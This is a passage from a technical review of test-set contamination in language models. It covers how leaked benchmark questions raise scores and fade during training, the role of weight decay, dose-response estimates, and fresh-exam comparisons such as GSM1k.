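OLMo 1B gained 15 points from the leak and lost 96% of that gain within 1% of its remaining training. OLMo 7B needed more text to forget the same leak, roughly in proportion to its size. It has 5.9 times as many parameters, and when Bordt and colleagues stretched OLMo 1B's forgetting curve by that factor, the curve nearly coincided with OLMo 7B's.

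At about 4 million tokens per step, the 7B model's 25,000 steps amount to about 100 billion tokens. If the number of tokens needed grows in proportion to model size, a 13B model would need about 190 billion tokens, roughly a tenth of Llama 2's pretraining, to lose as much of the gain from four copies. This estimate is weakly supported because it is based on only two model sizes. Both leaks also came well before the end of pretraining, while the models' parameters were still changing more at each step than they do near the end.

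### What weight decay contributes

Part of the forgetting comes from weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all parameters slightly at every step. With the widely used training algorithm AdamW, each step first multiplies the parameters by 1 − γλ and then adds the new update. Here γ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and λ is the strength of the weight decay. If a leaked question changed the parameters at step s, the share of that change still present at the final step T is

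w = (1 − γ₍s+1₎λ) · (1 − γ₍s+2₎λ) · … · (1 − γ₍T₎λ) ≈ exp(−λ · Σγ),

where the sum runs over all the steps after s. The share falls quickly while the learning rate is high and slowly near the end, when developers usually lower it.

Bordt and colleagues calculated w for several models whose training settings are public. It falls to practically zero for the first 40% of pretraining in OLMo 7B and the first 10% in Llama 3 405B. They conclude that these models have probably forgotten the data from those parts of pretraining.

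The same calculation is possible for Llama 2 13B. Touvron and colleagues trained it on two trillion tokens with λ = 0.1, in about 500,000 steps of about 4 million tokens each, and lowered the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00003 along a cosine curve. If we ignore the short warm-up, about 1% of an update made a quarter of the way through training survives to the end, compared with 14% of one made halfway, 58% at three quarters and 85% at nine tenths. By this measure, a leak in the first quarter of Llama 2's pretraining would have little effect on the final model, but one in the last quarter could keep most of its effect.

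In practice, models may forget faster than these figures indicate. Bordt and colleagues continued training a contaminated 124M model with four strengths of weight decay, from the usual 0.1 to an extreme 50. The strongest setting shortened forgetting from tens of thousands of steps to around a hundred, and at every setting the advantage on seen questions disappeared sooner than w fell. Without weight decay, the model still forgot a great deal, but somewhat more slowly, and its advantage on seen questions was still statistically significant after five multiples. Updates from new text presumably overwrite some of what the model learned about the leaked questions.

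The formula also leaves out the indirect influence of early updates. An early update changes the model that all later updates build on, so it can affect the final parameters even after its own share has shrunk to nothing. Bordt and colleagues therefore treat w as a rough guide to forgetting and measure the actual effect on scores in experiments.

### Planted questions in an 8B model

The closest experiment to a 13B pretraining run is *Hubble*, in which Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained 1B and 8B models on 100 or 500 billion tokens of English web text. In one version of each run, they planted test questions along with other text, such as book passages and invented biographies. They randomly assigned each question to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. All the planted text made up 0.08% of the tokens in the shorter runs and 0.016% in the longer ones.

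In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of the test questions raised accuracy on HellaSwag, PIQA and PopQA (a set of short factual questions). Bordt and colleagues could not detect a reliable effect from one copy, but the largest model they trained from scratch was a fifth the size of the 8B Hubble model. Training on five times as much data weakened the effect at nearly every repetition level and for nearly every kind of planted text.

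Training improved accuracy little or not at all on questions left out of the training data. Wei and colleagues found small improvements on unseen PopQA questions and in some HellaSwag tests, but accuracy fell on unseen WinoGrande questions. WinoGrande contains pairs of nearly identical sentences where a small change in wording reverses the answer. When one sentence of a pair was in the training data, the model did worse on the other than on completely new questions. It had apparently learned which noun was correct for the first sentence and chose the same noun for the second, where it was wrong.

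The models' memory of a question was also tied to its format. Wei and colleagues put some WinoGrande questions in the training data as lettered multiple choice, then tested the models on them as sentences with a blank to fill. The more often a question had appeared in training, the lower the 1B and 8B models' accuracy on it could fall in the new format. The models did worse on these reformatted questions than on questions they had never seen.

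Wei and colleagues trained other 1B and 8B models on 100 billion tokens that contained several rewordings of each planted MMLU question, written by GPT-4.1 mini. These models also failed to answer the original questions. Rewording alone doesn't explain the failure, because training on reworded MMLU questions had raised the score of Yang and colleagues' 13B model by 31 points. Wei and colleagues suspect that a handful of test questions in pretraining isn't enough to teach a model the task. Yang and colleagues' model, by contrast, had already finished pretraining and then trained only on reworded test questions.

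The failure was specific to the test questions. When the same models trained on reworded biographies, they could answer new queries about the people in them. At high repetition levels, the 8B model recalled details from a name alone better after training on rewordings than on exact copies. A biography states its facts directly, whereas an MMLU question requires picking one of four options, and a model of this size trained on 100 billion tokens may not yet handle that format well.

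Loss is a finer measure of what a model remembers than accuracy. Wei and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen planted question had a lower loss than a randomly chosen unseen one. If the model remembered nothing, this would happen half the time. For MMLU questions in the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens, the figure was 53% after one copy, so a single copy had almost no lasting effect in a run of this length. The figure rose to 63% after 4 copies, 86% after 16 and 100% after 64.

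Wei and colleagues also varied when the planted text appeared during training, using 1B models trained on 100 billion tokens. The final model had not memorised text that appeared only in the first quarter of the run. It memorised more when the copies were all in the last quarter than when the same copies were spread over the whole run.

This seems to conflict with a result from Bordt and colleagues. They compared questions within the same run and found that recall was strongest for those whose copies were spread most evenly, and weaker for those seen mostly near the end. But the copies were placed at random throughout training, so even the "late" questions had some early copies, and none had all its copies in the final quarter. In both studies, a leak early in pretraining had the least effect on the final score.

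### Large and vanishing effects

Some studies find that a few copies of a test raise scores considerably, and that larger models gain more. Bordt and colleagues find that many copies can have no effect after long training. *The Contamination Paradox*, a December 2025 workshop paper by Schaeffer and five co-authors, argues that these findings are consistent. It borrows the dose-response curve from medicine. The dose is the share of all training tokens that comes from test items, and the response is the benchmark score. Model size determines how much a given dose raises the score.

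For a test of b tokens that appears k times in a run of D tokens, the dose is

dose = k · b / D = k · b / (20 · m · N),

where N is the number of parameters and m the Chinchilla multiple. Training for twice as long halves the dose if the number of copies stays the same. Memorising the test then lowers the average training loss by only half as much, so the incentive described earlier becomes weaker. A larger model has more capacity, and it can memorise the test at a dose that leaves a small model unaffected.

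In the runs by Bordt and colleagues, the larger model gained more from a leak that made up a smaller share of its training data. Four copies of 10,000 questions come to about 2 million tokens. At one Chinchilla multiple, that is 0.08% of the training tokens for the 124M model and 0.006% for the 1.6B model, yet the gap was 5.9 points for the smaller model and 15.6 for the larger. At a fixed model size, diluting the leak shrank the gap. Extending the 124M model's run from 2 to 15 multiples cut the leak's share by a factor of 7.5 and reduced the gap for 12 copies from 18 points to an undetectable level.

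The effect of a leak depends on more than the dose. The Hubble models with text planted in the first quarter of training received the same dose as those with text planted in the last quarter, but only the late leak left a lasting effect. The dose is also the same for a long test that appears once and a short test that appears ten times, if both add the same number of tokens. A model probably remembers more of the short test, because each question is repeated. Measuring how the score depends on dose therefore requires keeping the test and the placement of the copies the same.

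### The dose in Llama 2 13B

Llama 2 13B trained on about 2 trillion tokens, a Chinchilla multiple of about 7.7 (2 trillion / (20 × 13 billion)). At 50 tokens per question, the average in Bordt and colleagues' experiment, one copy of MMLU has about 0.7 million tokens, equal to about 0.00004% of Llama 2's pretraining data. A copy that spells out all four options would be longer, perhaps twice as long.

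Yang and colleagues' fine-tuning on MMLU had a dose of 100%, nearly three million times as high, and no further training followed to weaken the memory. The table compares these two cases with the experiments on smaller models. For the smaller models, the gain is the gap between scores on seen and held-out questions. For the 13B model, it is the rise from the original score with question and options reworded.

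| Model and training | Copies of each question | Dose | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124M, pretraining on 2.5 billion tokens | 4 | 0.08% | 5.9 |
| 774M, pretraining on 15.5 billion tokens | 4 | 0.013% | 15.6 |
| 1.6B, pretraining on 32 billion tokens | 4 | 0.006% | 15.6 |
| 13B, pretraining on 2 trillion tokens | 1 | 0.00004% | not measured |
| 13B, fine-tuning on reworded MMLU only | 16 | 100% | 31.1 |

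The first three doses are for 10,000 questions. If the 16 copies that Yang and colleagues used had been scattered through Llama 2's pretraining data, the dose would have been about 0.0006%, a tenth of the dose that raised the 1.6B model's score by 15.6 points. The number of repetitions alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much a leak will raise a score.

If the effect depends on the number of copies per billion tokens, a 13B model trained on 2 trillion tokens would need 250 copies of each question to gain about as much as the 1.6B model gained from four, because its training run is 62.5 times as long. But larger models respond to fewer copies per billion tokens. If the effect instead depends on the number of copies per Chinchilla multiple, as the forgetting curves of OLMo 1B and 7B suggest, about 31 copies would be enough. Both figures assume that the copies are spread evenly over the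 run, and both extrapolate from models at most half the size of Llama 2 13B. Most of the evidence comes from models of 1.6B or less.

A score near 100% would take far more copies. For the 774M model, going from 4 to 32 copies raised accuracy on seen questions from 65% to 93%. If the 13B model also needed eight times as many, it would take roughly 250 to 2,000 copies. A developer could easily include that many on purpose, but a whole test is unlikely to be repeated that often by accident.

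Bordt and colleagues searched 100 billion tokens of their web training text for passages that matched their 44,000 test questions, which gives some idea of how often questions leak by accident. Most questions had no substantial match. Close matches came mainly from BoolQ, MMLU and ARC-Easy and usually occurred fewer than ten times. Some were full leaks, but others contained only the passage that a question refers to, or listed the four options without marking the right one.

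The MMLU contamination that Meta found in Llama 2's training data may have slightly inflated the 54.8% baseline in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Based on these estimates, the inflation was probably small, with a few copies spread over 2 trillion tokens. A leak concentrated in the last part of pretraining could have inflated the score more, because less text would follow it and weight decay would have removed little of its effect.

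### Clean fine-tuning can bring back a faded leak

A leaked question may still leave a trace in the model's parameters after it stops raising the score. Bordt (2025), in the talk *How much can we forget about data contamination?*, lists this as an open problem and asks whether a model could "remember" such questions again. All the measurements of forgetting above come from models that had just finished pretraining.

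*The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* tests how later stages of training change the effects of contamination. Kocyigit and Yildirim continued pretraining four released models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5B and 1.5B parameters and Gemma 3 with 1B and 4B, each on 25 billion tokens of web text, code and worked mathematics. For the contaminated version of each model, they put five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test items into the first 2 billion tokens. They trained a clean version on the same mixture without the test items.

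At first, the contaminated Qwen2.5 1.5B scored well above its uncontaminated counterpart, especially on MBPP. The lead then shrank, and by the end of the 25 billion tokens the two scored about the same. The other models showed no consistent advantage by then either. The 23 billion tokens after the leak are only 0.8 Chinchilla multiples for the 1.5B model and 0.3 for the 4B model. Bordt and colleagues' 124M model still had a visible gap after a full multiple, so forgetting was faster here. One possible reason is that GSM8K and MBPP require a written-out solution, and a model that has forgotten part of it may not reach the answer, whereas a slight preference for the right option is enough in multiple choice.

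Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both versions of every model on data for the same kind of task that contained no test items, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. For GSM8K, they used its official training problems. With GRPO, the model writes 16 attempts at each problem, and simple rules reward a correct answer and the right format.

The gap between the contaminated and clean versions opened again. Kocyigit and Yildirim report a gap of more than 2 points on both leaked benchmarks for every model and method except Qwen2.5 0.5B on GSM8K after supervised fine-tuning. Elsewhere, that model's gap reached 4 points. Supervised fine-tuning widened the gap more than GRPO did in every model except the 0.5B one. They left the smaller models out of the programming results because those models' scores were too erratic.

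These gaps are small compared with their error bars. Kocyigit and Yildirim calculate 95% confidence intervals from the number of test questions, with a half-width of

1.96 · √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is a model's accuracy, n is the number of questions, and SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two versions. At 60% accuracy, this gives about ±3.7 points for GSM8K, so a gap of 2 points is well inside that range and a gap of 4 points is just outside it. On the 500 test tasks of MBPP, the uncertainty is about ±6 points.

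The formula treats the two versions' scores as independent, although both answer the same questions, so it probably overstates the uncertainty from the choice of questions. But it leaves out random variation between training runs, and each clean run was compared with only one contaminated run. The stronger evidence is that nearly all the gaps point the same way across two model families and two kinds of task.

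Kocyigit and Yildirim also tested the contaminated models on GSM-Plus and HumanEval to see whether they had improved in general. After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models' lead grew on the leaked benchmarks, GSM8K and MBPP, but not on these other tests, which suggests that the models were recalling leaked items. After GRPO, the lead also grew on GSM-Plus and HumanEval, though less than on the leaked benchmarks. Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect that the leaked items helped partly because they were high-quality practice material and used the same prompt as the test.

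The evidence for a general improvement is weak. HumanEval has only 164 tasks, so at 40% accuracy the same formula gives an uncertainty of more than 10 points. GSM-Plus consists of altered GSM8K problems, which may be easier for a model that partly remembers the original solutions. A gain on GSM-Plus is therefore closer to the shallow generalisation that Spiesberger and colleagues measured on MuSR than to better mathematics overall. Schaeffer and colleagues' *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) also shows that later fine-tuning doesn't always restore the effect of a leak. In its runs with copies of MATH, fine-tuning lowered some test scores and raised others.

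Kocyigit and Yildirim subtracted the contaminated model's lead on GSM-Plus from its lead on GSM8K, so a larger difference means more recall and less general benefit. The difference grew with model size under supervised fine-tuning, but under GRPO it shrank and even became negative. They tested only two sizes in each family and the error bars are wide, so these results are a weak basis for predicting what a 13B model would do.

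If the trend for supervised fine-tuning held at 13B, a model with a few copies of GSM8K early in its pretraining could show no sign of contamination at first and then gain an unearned advantage from ordinary fine-tuning. That advantage would have to be many times larger than in these experiments to resemble the one in Yang and colleagues' model, which gained 67 points on GSM8K after training on the reworded test. Five copies whose effect had faded added about 2 to 4 points to the scores of models of up to 4B.

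## Memorising answers that must be written out in full

Most of the pretraining experiments described so far leaked multiple-choice questions. GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval instead require the model to write out a solution. The model predicts each token from the preceding text, including what it has already written, so a single wrong token can lead it away from a memorised solution.

Suppose that a model gives each next token of a memorised solution the probability p, as long as all the earlier tokens were right. The chance that it writes all n tokens correctly is then

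P = pⁿ

| Probability per token | 1 token | 100 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | 36.6% | 1.8% |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 90.5% | 67.0% |

If a model has a 1% chance of getting each token wrong, it will answer 99 out of 100 single-letter questions correctly, but about 98 out of 100 solutions of 400 tokens will contain an error. To have an even chance of writing 400 tokens without an error, the model needs a probability p of getting each token right of 0.5^(1/400), or about 0.9983.

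This arithmetic applies when the model samples, picking each token at random according to its probabilities. In greedy decoding, it always writes the most probable token, so it would reproduce the whole solution even if p were only 0.6 at every step. When sampling, the model divides its logits by a setting called the temperature, τ, before converting them into probabilities. Lowering the temperature favours the most probable token, which brings sampling closer to greedy decoding, and raising it gives the other tokens more chance.

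For example, suppose that at each step the right token has a probability of 0.99 and a single rival has 0.01, so the odds are 99 to 1. Temperature raises these odds to the power 1/τ. At τ = 0.7 they become about 709 to 1, and the chance of getting 400 tokens in a row right rises from 1.8% at τ = 1 to 57%. At τ = 1.5 the odds fall to about 21 to 1, and the model completes even a 100-token solution only 1% of the time.

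The score can be higher than these figures because GSM8K and MATH are scored only on the final answer. A model can depart from the memorised wording and still get the answer right.

### Up to 3,162 copies of MATH

In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (listed by ICML), Schaeffer and colleagues measured how models memorise written solutions by putting the MATH test set into their pretraining data. They trained models of 34M, 62M, 93M, 153M and 344M parameters from scratch on educational web text with 0, 1, 3, 10, 32, 100, 316, 1,000 or 3,162 copies of the test set. Each model trained for one Chinchilla multiple, and the copies replaced web text, so a larger leak did not lengthen training.

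One copy has about 1.4 million tokens, so a hundred copies make up 21% of the 34M model's training tokens but only 2% of the 344M model's. The highest copy counts fit only into the larger models' training data, since 1,000 copies already contain twice as many tokens as the 34M model's whole training run.

With greedy decoding, the scores stayed near zero up to ten copies and jumped close to the maximum at around 100. Multiple-choice questions need far fewer copies, since four were enough to raise the score of Bordt and colleagues' 124M model.

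If the jump depends on the number of copies per Chinchilla multiple, Llama 2 13B would need about 770 copies of MATH in its pretraining data. This estimate extrapolates from models at most 1/38 the size of Llama 2 13B, and larger models usually need fewer copies.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found a bug in the LM Evaluation Harness, the popular program they used for scoring. The program removed the box that marks the final answer in a MATH solution before searching for that answer, so the benchmark's own reference solutions scored only about 70%. They worked with the developers to fix the bug, but MATH scores from versions before August 2025 may be too low.

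### Can one copy beat unlimited clean training?

For each number of copies R, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the models' loss on the test:

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

C is the training compute, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. C₀ determines how far above E the small models' loss starts, and α determines how quickly the loss approaches E as compute increases. The estimate of E fell from 3.594 without a leak to 0.0347 with 316 copies. These losses correspond to average (geometric mean) probabilities of 2.7% and 96.6% for the correct next token.

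Almost all the contaminated models, including most of those with a single copy, had a loss below 3.594. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that one copy of the test can lower the loss more than unlimited training on the clean text. They note that this depends on the fitted curve holding at any amount of compute, and that it may conflict with other researchers' earlier claim that word-for-word memorisation after one exposure is an illusion.

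The claim is weaker than it sounds. The loss floor without a leak comes from fitting three numbers to five models, each trained once, and the largest is only ten times the size of the smallest. The floor also applies to one collection of web text, not to clean data in general. The models trained with one leaked copy had a lower loss but still scored near zero on the problems.

The proportion of leaked text in the training data also limits the claim. A single copy was 0.2% of the training data for the 34M model and 0.02% for the 344M model, but it would be only 0.00007% of Llama 2's 2 trillion tokens.

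### Longer training and fine-tuning

Schaeffer and colleagues extended some runs to up to 16 Chinchilla multiples without adding copies. The extra text lowered the loss on MATH in models trained on few copies, because it made them better in general, but raised it in models trained on many copies, because it diluted the leak. The effect changed direction at 32 copies for the 34M model and at only 1 copy for the 93M model.

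They interpret this to mean that larger models lose the advantage more easily. The 93M model may also have gained more from each copy and so had more to lose. Weight decay did not affect the result, because they had switched it off.

Fine-tuning on the MATH training problems lowered the test loss of models trained on fewer than ten copies of the leaked problems, made no difference at ten, and raised the loss above ten. On altered problems that were new to the models, fine-tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 conditions. The contaminated models were evidently learning from the training problems while forgetting the leaked ones.

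Kocyigit and Yildirim, by contrast, found that fine-tuning restored the effect of a leak after it had faded. They used larger, already pretrained models and compared scores instead of losses, so it is unclear from the two studies which difference explains the opposite results.

### Three regimes of memorisation

A constant p is a simplification, because the rest of a memorised solution usually becomes easier to predict once the model has the beginning. Schaeffer and colleagues measured this by giving the models the correct solution up to each position t and recording the loss on the next token. For most models, the loss followed the curve

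L(t) ≈ E + A · t^(−α)

Here E is the loss that remains no matter how much of the solution the model already has, A is the extra loss at the start, and α determines how quickly that extra loss shrinks. These symbols now describe how loss changes with position in a solution, rather than with compute.

A loss of L(t) corresponds to a probability of e^(−L(t)). The chance of writing all T tokens is the product of these probabilities, or e raised to minus the sum of the losses. Replacing the sum with an integral from 1 to T gives the survival formula:

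P(T) ≈ exp( −E · (T − 1) − [A / (1 − α)] · (T^(1−α) − 1) )

The term with E is the earlier arithmetic in another form, since an E of 0.01 corresponds to a p of 0.99. The term with A adds up the extra risk, most of which comes early in the solution. The formula gives three kinds of behaviour, shown here with invented values:

| Regime | E | A | α | 100 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
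| Exponential decoherence | 0.01 | 0 | – | 37% | 1.8% |
| Brittle memorisation | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 17% | 2.2% |
| Deterministic lock-in | 0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 84% | 83% |

In exponential decoherence, each token carries the same risk of failure, so long solutions almost never succeed. In brittle memorisation, the risk per token shrinks, but too slowly to stop the chance of success from falling towards zero as solutions get longer. In deterministic lock-in, the risk per token shrinks so fast that the total stays finite. With the values in the table, the chance of success never drops below e^(−0.2), or about 82%, however long the solution is. Schaeffer and colleagues associate lock-in with heavy contamination.

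Changing the temperature τ can move a model from one regime to another. When the right token is nearly certain, its loss is about equal to the odds against it. Temperature raises those odds to the power 1/τ, so the exponent α becomes roughly α/τ. A model with an α of 0.5 is brittle at a temperature of 1 but locks in at temperatures below 0.5.

The measured scores roughly matched this prediction. They stayed stable up to a temperature of 0.56, then dropped quickly. At a temperature of 1, models with 1,000 copies scored about a fortieth of their score with greedy decoding, while models with ten copies or fewer lost about half of their tiny scores.

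Raising the temperature reduced accuracy more on longer solutions. In the largest model with 316 copies, raising it from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% at 400 tokens. If the risk of error per token were constant, a 45% loss at 100 tokens would imply a loss of about 91% at 400 tokens (1 − 0.55⁴). The observed loss was at least that large.

Schaeffer and colleagues call high-temperature sampling a "truth serum" because it removed the advantage of contamination. However, their models had almost no mathematical ability, so the experiment cannot show how much a high temperature would harm solutions that a model works out rather than recalls. A 13B model that solves some problems and recalls others could lose accuracy on both.

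### Opposite results on reworded problems

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the contaminated models on two altered versions of MATH, one that changed only the wording and one that changed only the numbers. No model solved more than 0.04% of either version (two problems in 5,000) at up to 316 copies, the highest count they report for this test. The clean models did equally badly. By this measure, the contaminated models had memorised particular texts and learned nothing they could use on altered problems.

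By contrast, Yang and colleagues raised a 13B model's scores to 95.3% on the original GSM8K problems and 81.1% on HumanEval by training it on reworded items. The two experiments differ in how much the models trained on leaked items, whether those items were reworded or original, and how capable the models were before the leak.

With 316 copies, the test made up 65% of the 34M model's training tokens and 6% of the 344M model's, so the failure on MATH cannot be due to too little test data. Repeating the exact same wording too many times might be part of the reason.

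Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) provide some support for that in *ConStat*. They fine-tuned 18 models on GSM8K test items, starting from a 7B Llama 2 chat model and Microsoft's Phi-2. Their method compares a model's scores on the original test and another version of it, using other models to correct for differences in difficulty. Models that had trained for only one epoch, or on reworded items, mostly showed no significant drop on a reworded test. Among models that did drop significantly, the estimated inflation was on average 2.28 times as large when the comparison used entirely new problems, so rewording had removed less than half of it.

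The direction of the rewording has a moderate effect. Schaeffer and colleagues leaked the original wording and tested new wordings, while Yang and colleagues did the reverse. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) summarises an analysis by Xiao and Cheng of 74 versions of Llama 2 7B with known contamination on four benchmarks. Relative to a clean model, versions trained on the original test did 18.7 points better on the original wording than on paraphrases, and versions trained on paraphrases did 9.1 points worse. Both kinds did relatively better on the wording they had trained on, but neither gap resembles the total failure on MATH.

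Opoku and Banahene also ran an experiment similar to that of Schaeffer and colleagues, using four pretrained models of 1B to 1.7B parameters. They fine-tuned each model for three epochs on 1,000 examples, of which 100 were GSM8K problems in their original wording. They compared the change in accuracy on these problems with the change on 100 problems they had left out of the training set. The models wrote out their solutions in full.

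Leaking problems raised accuracy on them by an average of 25 points in their original wording and 19 points in new wordings with the same numbers, over four training runs per model. About 76% of the gain therefore remained after rewording (95% interval 50% to 113%), but this share varied widely between models. SmolLM2-1.7B gained 12.5 points on the original wording and only 4 on new wordings, while StableLM-2-1.6B gained slightly more on new wordings than on the original. Part of OLMo-2-1B's large gain came from avoiding a loss of accuracy, because in one run fine-tuning lowered its accuracy on the left-out problems by 34 points.

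This result makes the direction unlikely to be the main explanation. It is also evidence against size alone, since these models are only three to five times as large as Schaeffer and colleagues' 344M model. The gain carried over after only three exposures, although 316 copies in pretraining had not been enough. The most plausible reason is that Opoku and Banahene's models had finished pretraining and could already read a problem and do some arithmetic.

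### Evidence from 3B to 34B models

Hou and colleagues ran the experiment most similar to the 13B one. They trained Llama 2 7B, Pythia-12B and a small Gemma 4 model for five epochs on 660 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, mixed with 1,840 general examples. They trained one version of each model on the original problems and another on reworded problems with the original solutions. They then tested both versions on the original wording, sampling 50 solutions per problem at a temperature of 0.7.

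Hou and colleagues grouped problems by how hard they were for a clean model. They averaged the differences from that model's solution rates within each group, and then across the groups. For Pythia-12B, the average difference was 0.213 after training on the original wording and 0.191 after training on rewordings, so the difference with rewordings was 89% as large. The corresponding share was 78% for Llama 2 7B and 70% for Gemma. These shares only roughly measure transfer, because the averages include losses as well as gains and cover the unleaked problems too.

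A pretrained model can also recall written solutions when it samples. Hou and colleagues' averages imply that Llama 2 7B solved about 22% of all the problems before half of them were leaked in their original wording, and 54% afterwards. If accuracy on the unleaked half did not change, accuracy on the leaked half must have risen to about 87%. Sampled solutions to leaked problems stayed close to the greedy-decoded solution, while those to the other problems followed many different paths. The 37.6% that Zhou and colleagues' 7B model scored after training on the GSM8K test set is therefore not a general limit for written answers.

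In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten models of 3B to 34B parameters on the original tests. They measured the share of questions on which a model got the same result, right or wrong, before and after this contamination. After three epochs on the GSM8K test alone, the share was 73.7% with the original wording, 74.2% with synonyms and 77.1% with a stronger combination of changes. Contamination changed the result on about a quarter of the questions, whether or not they had been reworded.

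That looks like nearly complete transfer, but Sun and colleagues had no held-out items for comparison. Fine-tuning can change a model's results even on questions it has never seen, so some of the changes probably don't come from recall.

The experiments show that written answers can carry over from one wording of a question to another in pretrained models of roughly 1B to 12B parameters. The idea that pretraining makes this possible is still a conjecture. Schaeffer and colleagues did not train their small models on rewordings, and they used MATH, while the positive results come mainly from the easier GSM8K. A controlled test would train two models of the same size on the same leaked data, one starting untrained and the other fully pretrained.

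After a fairly short pretraining run, Wei and colleagues' 8B model could not use reworded MMLU questions to answer the originals, which fits the conjecture.

### Recalling the answer without the solution

Tests of long reasoning usually check only a short final answer. If a model recalls each token with probability 0.99, it reproduces a three-token answer 97% of the time, but practically never reproduces a 10,000-token solution. The model can therefore still recall the answer after it has lost the ability to reproduce the solution.

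Whether a model can use such an answer probably depends on what came before it in the leaked text. If the answer came directly after the question in training, the model can recall it from the question alone. If it always came at the end of a worked solution, the model may first need to write something close to that solution.

Opoku and Banahene fine-tuned StableLM-2-1.6B on 100 science questions from ARC-Challenge, each followed by the text of the correct option, and then scored it by which option it assigned the highest probability. Relative to questions left out of training, accuracy on the trained questions rose by 49 points with the original wording and by 51 points when the question was rewritten but the options were not. In a later run with the same training, they rewrote the options too, and accuracy still rose by 24 points.

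An earlier attempt shows that the leaked text must give the answer in the same form that is used for scoring. In that run, each training example ended with the letter of the correct option, but the scoring compared the text of the options. Accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 18 points because the model had mostly learned to prefer the first option.

In *LeakScale*, the effect of a leak also persisted after paraphrasing in a 7B and a 31B model, but the models only had to choose among four short values. None of these experiments leaked only the answer and then required the model to write a long solution before giving that answer. In that case, a model could recall the leaked number and write reasoning that leads to it, or its reasoning could lead to a different number. The comparison of three Qwen2.5 versions described earlier shows only that leaks can help on hard problems.

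Checking whether a model recites solutions could therefore miss a leak that matters. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) let four released base models keep writing after answering a test question and counted the other test items they reproduced. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96.3% of the HumanEval tasks with their complete reference programs and 80.1% of the GSM8K problems with their answers. None of the four models reproduced a complete item from MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems. Those problems may not have been in the training data, or their solutions may have been too long to reproduce exactly. In the second case, a model could still know many of the final answers.

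## Telling recall from problem-solving

A search for recited text can miss a leak, so a better check is to compare the model's accuracy on questions it could have recalled with its accuracy on questions where recall doesn't help. It is hard to make sure the two sets are equally difficult.

### A second GSM8K

A fresh exam is a set of new questions written to match an old benchmark. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) compared about 60 models on GSM8K and on GSM1k, a fresh exam of 1,205 problems. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, spent about $180,000 on GSM1k. Human writers looked at three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and wrote a new one with the same number, without help from language models. Other annotators then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the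 researchers dropped any problem where the answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed this check and a final audit. The answers to these problems tended to be slightly larger than GSM8K's, so the team discarded another 170 problems to make the two sets more alike.

The evidence that GSM8K and GSM1k are equally hard is good but not conclusive. Annotators who saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. With so few people, the difference is uncertain by roughly 0.8 problems either way, so the test could have missed a moderate difference in difficulty. Two models from before GSM8K's release also did about equally well on both sets, but one of them, the largest GPT-2, solved less than 1% of either, so its scores are weak evidence.

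The table gives percentage scores for all five 13B models in the study, plus GPT-4 and the model with the largest gap for comparison. The gaps are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 |
| Xwin-Math-13B | 66.0 | 59.6 | 6.4 |
| CodeLlama 13B Python | 22.3 | 17.9 | 4.4 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 23.6 | 21.5 | 2.1 |
| CodeLlama 13B Instruct | 26.7 | 26.2 | 0.5 |
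| Llama 2 13B | 23.6 | 24.6 | −1.1 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 92.3 | −1.2 |

For a model that solves about 60% of the problems, the gap has a standard error of

√(0.6 · 0.4 / 1,319 + 0.6 · 0.4 / 1,205) ≈ 0.02,

or 2 points, so a gap below 4 points could easily be chance. Llama 2 13B shows no gap at all, which suggests that the GSM8K baseline in Yang and colleagues' experiment was clean.

Xwin-Math-13B, a version of Llama 2 13B fine-tuned for mathematics, scores 42 points higher than Llama 2 13B on GSM8K and 35 points higher on GSM1k, so more than four fifths of its improvement carries over to new problems. By the formula S = a + c · r · (1 − a), recall could explain its 6.4-point gap if the model had recalled about one in six of the problems it would otherwise have missed. Yang and colleagues' 13B model scored 95.3% on GSM8K. If it gained only format practice besides recall, it would solve about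 35% of a fresh exam, a gap of 60 points. No model in the GSM1k study had a gap close to that size.

A leak is only one possible cause of a gap. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K test text. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger gaps. The paper's abstract reports this relationship as r² = 0.36, but the main text reports a correlation of 0.36, which fits the paper's other statistics better. A correlation of 0.36 would mean that the probabilities account for only about 13% of the variation in the models' ranking by gap. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B had a gap of 7.2 points although it assigned the test text a fairly low probability. The researchers suspect that the reward model used in its training, which grades individual reasoning steps, passed on information about GSM8K solutions. The Llemma models had almost no gap, although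 their public training data contains a few GSM8K items.

Developers can also produce a gap by collecting training data similar to GSM8K, or by keeping whichever version of a model scores best on it. *Excess Separability* (2026) gives two more possible explanations, imperfect matching between the two sets of problems and overfitting to GSM8K's surface conventions. It proposes checking the matching independently by testing whether a classifier can tell the two sets apart using only features unrelated to memory. If the classifier does no better than chance, the matching worked.

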